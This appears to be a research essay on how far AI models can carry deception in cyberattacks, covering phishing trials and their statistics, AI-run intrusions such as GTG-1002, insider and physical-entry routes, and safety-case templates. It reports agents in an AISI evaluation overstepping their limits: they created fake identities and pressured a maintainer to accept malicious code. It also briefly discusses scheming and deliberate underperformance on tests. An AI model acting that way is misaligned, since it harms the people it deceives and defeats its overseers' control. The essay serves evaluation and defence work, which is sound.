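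Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a phishing click makes the attacker money, so they estimated profits using rates from online marketing. Between 0.6% and 7.9% of marketing clicks lead to a purchase, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. With the median rate and Braunschweig's 10% click rate, an attacker would need about 1,270 emails for a 95% chance of one success, which would cost less than $40. Online purchases are a doubtful proxy for successful phishing, and a company that received 1,270 such emails would have many chances to notice the attack. But the example shows that an attack can be cheap even when few emails succeed.

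How much an attacker can do with a stolen password depends on the organisation. Requiring a second proof of identity can make the password useless, unless the attacker also tricks the employee into giving that away, as happened at Odido. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account access only to what its owner needs, so that a successful deception exposes less. Requiring help desk staff to call employees back on a registered number before resetting a password would stop many impostors, however persuasive, provided the staff follow the rule under pressure.

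None of these trials tested such procedures. They measured how people respond to emails, mostly at universities, so they can't show how often a given model would get into a given company. A trial that used real help desk staff and the organisation's normal checks could give a misleading picture of a model's persuasive skill, because weak checks could let a mediocre model succeed and strong checks could stop a very persuasive one.

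### What a null result allows

If a model tries to deceive 100 people and nobody complies, the result limits how high its success rate is likely to be but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 refusals in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 2.95%, so a model that succeeds with nearly 3% of people would fail with all 100 about one time in twenty. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound, and for n people it is approximately 3/n.

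A success rate of 2.95% is enough to do harm. At that rate, by the same calculation that gave the upper bound, the model's chance of deceiving at least one of 100 new targets is 1 − 0.05, or 95%. A trial in which it deceived none of 100 people is still consistent with that risk. The true rate may be zero, but the trial can't distinguish zero from 2%.

To show that the chance of deceiving anyone among 100 targets is below 5%, a developer would have to show that the rate per person is below about 0.05%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take a trial of roughly 5,840 people in which no one was deceived. In general, the trial needs about 58 times as many people as the attacker would target. The largest group at Braunschweig had only 3,177 recipients. A single success would raise the bound, and at the click rates measured so far, one would occur long before the trial ended.

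These calculations also assume that the people in the trial resemble an attacker's likely targets. If the volunteers are unusually alert, or the researchers have warned them, the upper bound applies only to alert people, and the rate for everyone else could be higher.

If an attack requires one particular administrator to comply, and the attacker gets only one attempt, 100 refusals by similar administrators would be good evidence that the attempt will probably fail. A null result is therefore less reassuring the more people the attacker can try, and that number depends on the attack rather than the model.

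### Field trials, surveys and simulated victims

Field trials are the best evidence of how often deception works, because people receive the message in their own inbox while thinking about something else. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on who falls for phishing, says that such trials closely resemble real life, while people who sort emails in a controlled experiment may decide differently than they would at work. For example, the long field study in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found no link between gender and falling for phishing, although several earlier studies had found one, two of which relied on role play or quizzes.

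But ethics limit what a field trial can include, and more realistic deception is harder to justify using on people who haven't agreed to it. The Braunschweig staff council and administration required the warning, as well as anonymous data so that nobody could face consequences for clicking. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field trial would have meant sending real workplaces deceptive messages that mentioned coworkers by name.

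Surveys are better at showing why a message works than how often. The workers in the study by Francia and colleagues knew that every message was simulated phishing, and they still said they would open the link in 37% of cases. That is far above the click rates at Braunschweig, where nobody knew which messages were fake. The workers may have been judging how good each email was instead of predicting what they would do. Comparisons within a survey are more trustworthy than its overall rates, since the same people judge every version under the same conditions. In both the survey and the field trial, personal detail made messages more effective on average.

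Surveys can also make AI look good by comparing it with weak phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails based on social media posts than of real phishing emails from a database. Real phishing is often crude, so we can infer little from this result about how the AI would compare with a skilled human. Participants also had no chance to click.

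Simulating victims is the cheapest method and the least reliable. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes human experiments as costly, slow and limited in how many scenarios they can explore, but notes that earlier simulations did not capture human psychology well. Researchers have since tried giving a language model a personality and asking it how it would react to a phishing email. Meta also used a model as the victim in CyberSecEval 3.

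Heiding and colleagues produced some evidence of how much the choice of model matters when simulating phishing targets. They asked two models how suspicious each of the 51 AI-written emails from their trial was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all 51 as suspicious, while GPT-4o rated only 15% of them as suspicious. About 55% of the people who received the emails clicked. A simulated employee based on Claude might therefore have fallen for none of the emails, and one based on GPT-4o for nearly all of them, so neither would have predicted the human click rate. The comparison is indirect because the models were judging the emails, not simulating employees. But it suggests that a model's failure to deceive another model is poor evidence that it would fail to deceive people.

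Simulations can still help testers find mistakes in a test before running it on people. Researchers would have to show that the simulated victims respond as people do to a range of messages, including messages not used to tune the simulation, before treating the results as evidence of real success rates.

### Why older models give lower bounds

The models in all these trials are old. The results that Heiding and colleagues published in 2026 first appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o and finished collecting data in May 2025. The Braunschweig system used models small enough to run on one processor. Czybik and colleagues avoided the stronger models available online because their imagined attacker wanted to stay hidden. ChatGPT compiled better profiles when they tried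 it on a few people who had consented.

Such results are a lower bound on what AI can do for a phisher. Anyone can still run the Braunschweig models, so an attacker facing the same people under the same conditions should be able to do at least as well today. A stronger model would probably do better, given how much the human expert gained from the same public information.

It seems wrong to treat the expert's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. The expert had seven minutes per target, and a model could spend hours on each at little cost. There is also no reason why human skill should be the limit. In an earlier study by Heiding and others, which Czybik and colleagues describe, emails by GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44% and those by people up to 79%. A year later the AI and the experts both got 54%, partly because the experts' rate was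 lower the second time.

The bound applies to the model's ability, and actual click rates could still fall as people and filters adapt. In earlier training exercises at Braunschweig in 2024, 5.3% and 7.0% of staff clicked, compared with 4.1% for the similar password email in the experiment. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have become more alert, though holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

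Old trials are therefore useful to a developer only if they show that a model could deceive people. If a 2024 model could, the developer would need a good reason to claim that its more capable model can't. An old model's failure to deceive anyone would be almost no evidence about a new one, so the developer would have to run the trial again.

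## How far AI systems have carried deception in real intrusions

Attackers regularly use AI to prepare intrusions, sometimes for phishing. It is much less clear how often an AI system has deceived someone in a live conversation during a real attack, because journalists tend to assume AI was involved without showing that it was. AI did most of the work in a few intrusions, but accounts of those describe technical attacks and mention no deceived employees.

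### Writing for a human attacker

Verizon's 2026 report found that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, and some sought help with 40 or 50. The data came from Anthropic. According to the blogger jcmunera, it covered 793 attackers who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026 and whom Anthropic penalised for misuse.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) extended Anthropic's data by a month and analysed 832 banned accounts. It matched each account's activity to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, this time finding a median of 16 techniques per account. The two medians should be read as one finding, from one company's service. The data leave out attackers who used other models or whom Anthropic didn't catch, and the 832 include only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify.

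| What the attacker used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

The first four uses are the most common in the data, and none of them is deception. But phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access that Verizon observed, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

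This gives some support to the view that attackers mainly lack technical skill, since most of them asked for technical help. However, people also use AI to save time on things they could do themselves, and a count of requests can't separate the two motives. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so it isn't surprising that their users wanted programs. Requests for deceptive messages may also be undercounted, because they can look too ordinary to get an account banned.

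Between the first and second halves of the year, attackers' use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6% and for tool development by 12%. Their use of it for looking up accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9%, and for automated data theft by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues think attackers are starting to use AI for work inside networks as well as for preparation.

Guru and colleagues also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The highest- and lowest-scoring attackers used AI for spear phishing about equally often. The 54 who used it to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all attackers. These results seem to suggest that help with phishing matters less, though they may partly reflect the scoring method, which gives moving through networks one of the highest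 risk weights. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

AI mostly helped attackers with familiar methods. For the typical technique in AI-assisted malware, Verizon found 55 existing malware examples that did the same thing, and under 2.5% of its observations involved techniques with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning it automated and scaled up what defenders already knew how to detect, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. (The headline is misleading, because software flaws overtook stolen credentials in Verizon's figures, whether or not AI had helped to exploit them.) Verizon warned that its conclusion might already be obsolete, and its data do not cover Claude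 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

None of these numbers measures how many people AI-written messages have fooled. The email trials are better evidence of that, although they don't measure how often criminals use such messages. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap for AI-generated content in scams and other crimes. Many cases are on record, but there is only limited systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

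### Conversations by telephone and text

Holding a conversation is harder than writing an email, because the attacker has to respond to doubts as they arise, but it may work better. Verizon found that in phishing simulations, the median success rate for voice calls, text messages and similar approaches was 40% higher than for email (for example, 7% instead of 5%). The figure comes from only 35 campaigns and doesn't compare AI with human callers.

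In early August 2026, callers tried to get into several large American investment firms, including Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma and Citadel. Point72 told investors it had been attacked but had no initial sign that client information was stolen, and Two Sigma said it had stopped the attempt. These details come from a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal as *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026).

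The evidence of AI in that article is weak. Anonymous sources said that the attackers used voice phishing, in which criminals "use technology to mimic voices". This reads more like a definition of voice phishing than a finding about these calls, and it is a poor definition because callers can use their own voices. The remarks about AI come from two executives whose companies sell IT or security services. One of them, Vinod Paul of Align Managed Services, said that attackers who could once target 50 organisations could now target 1,000, and that they could copy the voices of people they had listened to. He was talking about attacks on Wall Street in general, and the article doesn't say that he had investigated this one.

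Other articles sounded more certain. On the day Bloomberg published its article, Cohen (2026) reported as fact in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* that the hackers had used AI voice cloning, but cited only Bloomberg as a source for the attacks. A day later, Randall (2026) wrote in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* that AI was "supercharging" such methods, and cited a survey by Mutare, a company that sells voice security. The survey is about how seriously organisations take the threat, so it doesn't show who or what was speaking on these calls.

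Google linked the phone scam campaign against US hedge funds to BlackFile, a group now called Redact that poses as IT staff, according to TechRadar's *Top US hedge funds targeted by major vishing campaign*. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Hackers Target Blackstone, CME and Other Wall Street Firms in Phone-Based Scam* that the attackers also intercepted login codes in real time.

*IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes a similar campaign that the security firm Arctic Wolf investigated. A person claiming to be from the company's IT department phones an employee, often a director or vice president, talks them through what sounds like a routine security update, and sends a link to a fake login page. The page passes the employee's details to the real service and captures the resulting session, which lets the attackers in without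 another login. They then search the company's files and copy them in bulk. Arctic Wolf found hundreds of web addresses imitating real companies and noted strong similarities to the group behind BlackFile. The same people may be behind both campaigns, though Arctic Wolf cautions that the various names could belong to affiliates.

Markovic doesn't mention AI, and says the attackers control the fake page and admit each victim manually. So AI use in the hedge-fund calls was only assumed, and nobody in the account of the Microsoft 365 campaign claims it. Attackers could still have used AI in either case to research employees or draft what to say. To find out whether the calls used a synthetic voice, someone would have to examine recordings, as a voice expert did in the Odido case.

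Voice cloning also may not help much in attacks like these. Employees at a large company don't know what everyone in the IT department sounds like, so a stranger's voice is good enough. Cloning is more useful for impersonating someone the victim knows, such as a boss. For fake help desk calls, the ability to hold a conversation would be more valuable, because a system that could do that might call hundreds of people at once.

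Some researchers have tested text conversations, but with models in place of victims. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models could protect people looking for a home online. They prepared 300 conversations, 240 of them scams. In some of the scams, the supposed agent had no right to rent out the property. In others, the agent and property were genuine but the payment was directed to an unauthorised account. Five models each read the conversations in up to five stages, and at each stage could let the conversation continue, ask for verification, give a warning or stop it.

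No model explicitly endorsed a harmful step, but the share of scams in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%, depending on the model. Models sometimes intervened for the wrong reason, or identified the problem but did not act on it. Every model received the same messages, so the difference came from the models, not from the scammer. This is another reason to distrust success rates against simulated victims.

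The scammer's lines were also fixed in advance, so the test provides little evidence about the skill that matters most in a live call, which is changing the story when the listener becomes suspicious. The test is more relevant to companies that let AI assistants handle requests from staff or customers, since an intruder might try to deceive the assistant instead of a person.

### Intrusions that AI carried out

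The clearest criminal example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted and reported in November 2025. Guru and colleagues call the attacker GTG-1002 and say it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attacker ran Claude Code on a computer with standard hacking tools and connected them so Claude could use them directly. Claude suggested and executed commands, and decided during the attack what to do next and which data to take.

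AI use is well established in the case of GTG-1002, because Anthropic could see what the attacker did with Claude. The account covers reconnaissance, exploitation, movement between machines and data theft, but mentions no attempt to deceive an employee. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100, though it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the software around the model, which let Claude link many stages of an attack into one operation.

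The second example comes from security researchers at the startup Cathedral, which reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software, according to both Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, and Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

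Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had obtained a limited set of internal information, but said the intrusion had not exposed its source code, its models' weights or users' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. The two companies agree that the intrusion happened, but the claim that AI agents did the work is Cathedral's own. Neither news report mentions any employee being deceived.

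The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also relied on software flaws, and CSIS mentions nobody whom they deceived.

These cases are good evidence for the technical view because they show that AI systems can now break into organisations without deceiving anyone. They are much weaker evidence that the same systems would have failed at deception. GTG-1002 gave Claude hacking tools, so hacking was the expected result. A model with a phone line, an email account and a list of employees might have tried deception instead. Security researchers also have a reason to avoid deceiving staff, since companies that invite outsiders to look for flaws often forbid it.

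### Whether attackers needed both skills

Deception and technical skill can substitute for each other as ways of getting in. The Microsoft 365 attackers got into companies' files by calling employees and deceiving them, while Cathedral's agents got into a company's business systems through software flaws. Even a complete defence against one of these methods would have left an organisation exposed to the other.

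In the phone attacks, though, the attackers needed both a caller and a fake login page. Without the page, a caller might have learned a password but would probably have been stopped by the second proof of identity. Few people would have visited the page if nobody had called them. Building a page that relays a login takes some technical skill, but attackers can then adapt it for hundreds of companies, whereas they have to hold a new conversation with every victim.

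These attackers were therefore probably limited more by the number of people who could make convincing calls than by their technical skill. An AI caller could ease that limit even if it were worse than a person. Suppose, using invented rates, that a human caller succeeds at 2% of organisations and an AI caller at 1%. With Paul's figures of 50 targets for the human and 1,000 for the AI, the human would get into one organisation and the AI into ten.

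The attackers would then have ten organisations' files to search instead of one, and the work after entry, which is the kind GTG-1002 gave to Claude, might become the new limit. A group with both an AI caller and an AI agent inside the network could, in principle, run many attacks with few people. None of the cases above shows anyone combining the two, and the low share of banned accounts that used AI to move through networks suggests that most attackers were not close to doing so by March 2026.

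GTG-1002 seems to have faced a different limit. Its targets included government systems, and spies who want to stay in a network need to do a lot of skilled work after they get in. A model that was good only at conversation would have been little help with that. The people who want to test technical skill are probably right about what matters most for attackers of this kind. But a technical score would be a poor measure of how much a model could help groups like the Microsoft 365 callers, who need only one executive's account to reach a company's documents.

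Technical intrusion can also make social engineering easier. Cathedral's agents reached Slack messages and meeting transcripts full of the names, projects and internal jargon that make an impostor believable. The Odido caller had to learn such jargon before he had any access. An agent that got into a company's sales software but could go no further by technical means might use what it found there to pose as a colleague.

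## Manipulated insiders and physical entry

An intruder can bribe an employee or get hired instead of posing as a colleague. Some attackers get people to carry infected devices into a building, or walk in themselves under a pretext. The cyber tests described earlier include none of these methods. They are alternatives to hacking for most online targets, but they may be the only way to reach a target in a guarded room or on a network isolated from the internet.

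### Routes through people and premises

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, examines how AI developers can stop intruders from stealing their models. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories, mostly routes that attackers had already used successfully. The list includes social engineering as a way to compromise credentials. Two whole categories, containing 12 of the 38 routes, concern people and premises. "Human intelligence" includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, and "Unauthorized physical access" ranges from leaving an infected device where staff will find it to a military takeover.

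The experts also estimated how likely each route was to work against an average technology company with basic security, for attackers with different levels of resources. A route counts as working if it brings the attacker closer to the model, even if stealing it would take more steps. The table gives some of RAND's scores as the probabilities they stand for.

| Route | Amateur, $1,000 | Criminal group, $1 million | State agency, $10 million | State's top priority, $1 billion |
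|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | up to 20% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Leaving an infected device for staff to find | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Direct physical access to a system | up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
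| Reaching an isolated network | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

By these estimates, a criminal group is about as likely to succeed with a bribe as with a zero-day, though AI developers treat only the zero-day as a major warning sign. The estimates are rough, and experts disagreed much more about attacks through people or physical entry than about digital attacks. The figures for criminal groups may also overstate outsiders' chances, because RAND put disloyal employees in the same category and scored each category by its most capable member.

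### Bribed staff

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to steal customer data. Coinbase said in *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) that the agents had abused their access to customer support systems, and that the criminals got no passwords, private keys or funds. The news site CyberScoop reported that they got names, addresses, images of identity documents and some internal company documents. The theft affected 69,461 people, according to a Maine filing cited in CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme*. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom, and Fortune (2025) reported that repairs and reimbursements could cost it $180 million to $400 million.

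The agents could already open the records, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the criminals needed an exploit. The criminals wanted the data to trick customers into sending them money.

In the months before the ransom demand, Coinbase caught support agents collecting information they didn't need for their work, and fired them. It didn't conclude that they had all been part of one campaign until the demand arrived, according to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025).

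An attacker offering a bribe has to find an employee who might accept, make a believable offer and pay. Opinion-change tests and phishing trials don't measure the ability to do this.

### Impostors on the payroll

In April 2026 the US Justice Department announced prison sentences of nine years and nearly eight years for two Americans who had helped North Koreans get remote IT jobs at more than 100 American companies. The scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. It earned the North Korean government more than $5 million. Some of the workers gained access to source code and other sensitive data, and someone overseas took export-controlled technical files from a Californian defence contractor.

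The impostors got what a real employee gets, including a company laptop and an account. They presumably needed enough IT skill to be hired and keep the job, but the announcement mentions no software exploits.

Although the jobs were remote, the scheme depended on people at American addresses. Helpers kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes and attached devices that let the workers overseas control them. A later Justice Department announcement, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, reports that the two were the seventh and eighth "laptop farmers" sentenced in five months. An AI system that applied for such a job might do the work well, but it would also need someone to receive the laptop.

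RAND's experts gave a criminal group at most a 20% chance of planting a candidate. They were considering people whom an attacker trains in advance for sensitive roles, which is slow and expensive. The North Korean scheme had government support but mostly needed stolen identities and a few helpers, so RAND's estimate may be too low for ordinary remote jobs.

### Malware carried inside

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, had to reach computers at the Natanz plant that were not connected to the internet. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic from a front company. The engineer gathered information that helped the developers and later delivered the malware on a USB drive. According to Dark Reading's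 *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*, the engineer either installed it directly or infected the system of a colleague, who unknowingly passed it on.

These accounts rely on unnamed intelligence sources. A later investigation by the newspaper De Volkskrant found instead that a Dutch engineer had used a water pump to deliver the malware, according to HITB's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*.

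Versions of Stuxnet from 2009 and 2010 seem to have reached the plant by a different route. In *Stuxnet* (2014), the security firm Kaspersky traced them to five Iranian organisations, most of which worked on industrial control systems, and concluded that the attackers had probably infected these organisations to reach the plant. One version infected its first computer only hours after its developers finished it, which almost rules out delivery by USB drive. An engineer could then have carried the malware from one of these organisations into the plant on a laptop or drive during ordinary work. If so, the attackers still needed a person to carry it in, but did not have to talk to anyone.

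The Stuxnet attackers needed technical skill as well as a way into Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) found that the malware used zero-days and the first known rootkit (software that hides an intruder's changes) for industrial controllers. An attacker who was good at recruiting spies but only average at programming would have got a USB drive into Natanz with no effective malware on it. Stuxnet therefore supports the view that the most destructive attacks need rare technical skill, but it also shows that this skill was not enough without access to the site.

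Other attackers have crossed the same kind of gap with less effort. RAND attributes a 2008 malware infection at the US Department of Defense to a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East.

### Impostors in the building

Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keyloggers, which record what people type, on computers at the London office of the bank Sumitomo Mitsui. According to RAND, they were trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND doesn't explain how they got into the building or whether they had to persuade anyone to let them in.

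The disguise got the thieves to the computers, and the keyloggers could then capture passwords. Planting such a device takes little technical skill, and RAND found that a cable that can give an attacker remote control of a computer costs as little as $180. The thieves would still have needed to know how the bank made transfers and to complete one before anyone stopped it.

### When human help is necessary

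A model attacking an online target can look for a software flaw if it fails to deceive anyone. If the target is in a guarded room or on an isolated network, the model needs a person to act for it because it has no body. It might hack a digital lock, but someone would still have to enter the room.

An attack can't be more likely to succeed than any step it requires. Suppose, for illustration, that a model acting alone could get the human help it needs in 2% of attempts. Even with perfect hacking skill, it would then succeed in at most 2% of attempts. For an online target, which the model might be able to attack without human help, the same 2% would be a poor measure of the overall danger.

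Good evidence that a model can't get people to act for it would therefore be more reassuring about isolated targets than about online ones. But this applies mainly to a model acting by itself, because human attackers can supply someone to act for them, as Stuxnet's creators did.

A low persuasion score wouldn't be enough either. The person who picked up the USB device in the car park may never have communicated with the attackers, and an engineer who takes an infected laptop to work hasn't been persuaded of anything. Testers would need to find out whether the model can get people to do what the attack requires by any means, including paying them and exploiting their routines.

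Network isolation also sometimes fails. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on classified networks whose owners test for it. Malware already inside could use such a lapse to send data out without anyone's help.

For some targets, an attacker needs almost nothing except a person's cooperation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to the techniques that AI developers use to improve their models. Stealing a large model means copying terabytes of data, but an employee can give away a technique in a short conversation, and the attacker may need only enough technical skill to understand it. Experts at the study's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the most important threat.

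### Has an AI recruited anyone?

There seems to be no public case of an AI system recruiting an insider at a target organisation or using a person to get into a building. The nearest incident happened online in July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given AI agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

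Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute, which counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused.

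The maintainer was an insider in the broad sense, with the authority to accept the code. The incident supports the argument for including people in cyber tests, because an agent that could contact a real person tried to deceive them without authorisation. A single refusal is little evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. RAND cites a 2024 case in which a maintainer unknowingly added a backdoor to a common Linux program. Such code might reach an isolated network if staff there install updates by hand.

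An AI agent could hire people to do physical tasks. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an agent with a means of payment can already use online labour platforms to commit physical crimes, and that the workers might not know what they were contributing to. Krook relies on legal analysis and scenarios, and does not test whether an agent could do this.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied 303 tasks on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, where the typical pay was $25. Of these tasks, 99 came through software channels, and one account posted 20 of them with a median gap of 28 seconds, although a person could have been directing the software. Only 14 of the 303 tasks required someone to be physically present. Krook quotes one task, posted by an agent, to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door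 of a Barcelona club.

Seven tasks required workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to an automated system. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that an attacker could use the same arrangement for pretext calls, with workers who think they are gathering harmless information. The workers would have had trouble finding out who was hiring them, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human. But it's doubtful how much work anyone did, because 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no record of a worker filling the position.

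Krook also discusses a man who climbed into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, planning to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot about the plan, and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. The plan was the man's own, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can encourage somebody to enter a guarded place, but not that an AI system could recruit a person for its own plan.

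An AI agent can hire a stranger to do physical tasks, but without a staff badge, that person would have to deceive the staff or find an employee willing to help to get into a guarded room. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals for break-ins, and that recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. An AI agent could use the same tactics to hide that it isn't human, at least until a recruit insisted on meeting in person.

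## How a claim of inability can account for deception

When a developer divides a claim of inability into parts small enough to test, deception can get left out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and AISI, works through such an argument for cyber risk. It sets out what a developer would have to claim, and with what evidence, to show that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

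### The cyber template

The template's top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional ones, which a developer can list and test, and novel ones, which the developer would have to watch for after release. They then divide the conventional attacks into "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The methods they list include spear phishing, developing malware, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They define a spear phishing campaign as a type of cyberattack, so the template includes deception at this level.

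They work out only one branch in full. In it, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about cybersecurity, with $1,000 and several weeks. The method is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

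Nobody can safely test that on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks to stand in for the real ability. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer has to show, through experiments or expert opinion, that a poor score on these tasks predicts poor performance in a real attack. It then tests the model working alone, under a person's supervision or as a person's assistant, depending on the attack. Finally, it has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model didn't fail on purpose.

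This branch includes no one for the model to deceive. That isn't a mistake in the template, because Goemans and colleagues offer the branch as an illustration and leave room for other branches. But a developer that copied only this branch would be drawing a conclusion about cyber risk as a whole from evidence about vulnerabilities alone.

### Testing the easiest attack first

A developer can't test every combination of attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if an AI model can't help with basic attacks, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the other risk models.

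A model that fails at one attack will probably fail at another that requires the same skills and more. For example, a model that can't exploit a flaw when given a description of it probably can't discover and exploit an unknown one. But deceiving people and exploiting software require different skills, and someone who is bad at coding can be good at deceiving people over the phone. A model's failure to exploit software is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't deceive a help desk.

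If deception is easier than hacking, the rule requires the developer to test it first. RAND's experts thought deception was easier for human amateurs, and there is some evidence that the same has been true of models. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes tests that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which manipulation and deception were the most advanced of the dangerous abilities measured. In one test, the model tried to trick participants into clicking a suspicious link or running code. Models have since improved so much at hacking that it may now be the easier of the two for the best of them, so a developer would need to check each model.

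The comparison also has to be between whole attacks, because an attack that begins with a phone call is still hard if the remaining steps are very hard. A phone call may be the easiest way to get a login at an electricity company, but the login may be for an office computer that has no connection to the turbines.

A phishing branch would need its own thresholds too. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers by their experience and resources in cybersecurity, but an apprentice with two years in the job may be worse at deceiving people than the data analyst. The developer would have to measure how well people of different backgrounds deceive others without the model, and consider how many people an attacker can reach. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks to future research, but a model may help phishers mainly by enabling such attacks.

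They do warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Leaving out deception can unintentionally have the same effect, because fluent models tend to be fairly good at deceiving people.

### Drawing the missing branch

A diagram of the abilities an attack requires makes such an omission easier to notice. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) discusses how developers could argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the paper, most tests of dangerous abilities start from a capability graph, although evaluators rarely write it down. Each point on the graph is an ability, and an arrow from one to another means the first contributes to the second. The evaluators choose tasks that measure the abilities,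 run them, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the ability at the top.

For a theft like the one at Odido, the ability at the top would be copying the customer records. That depends on getting in, obtaining the necessary access rights and removing the data unnoticed. Getting in depends on either exploiting software or deceiving an employee. Obtaining the rights can also depend on deception, since an intruder can trick an administrator into granting them.

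Balesni and colleagues list what has to be true before a low result is reassuring:

- The graph includes every ability that could lead to the harm.
- The tasks cover every ability on the graph, or poor results on the tested abilities reliably predict poor results on the others.
- The tasks are realistic enough to predict what the model would do in use.
- The testers bring out something close to the model's best performance.

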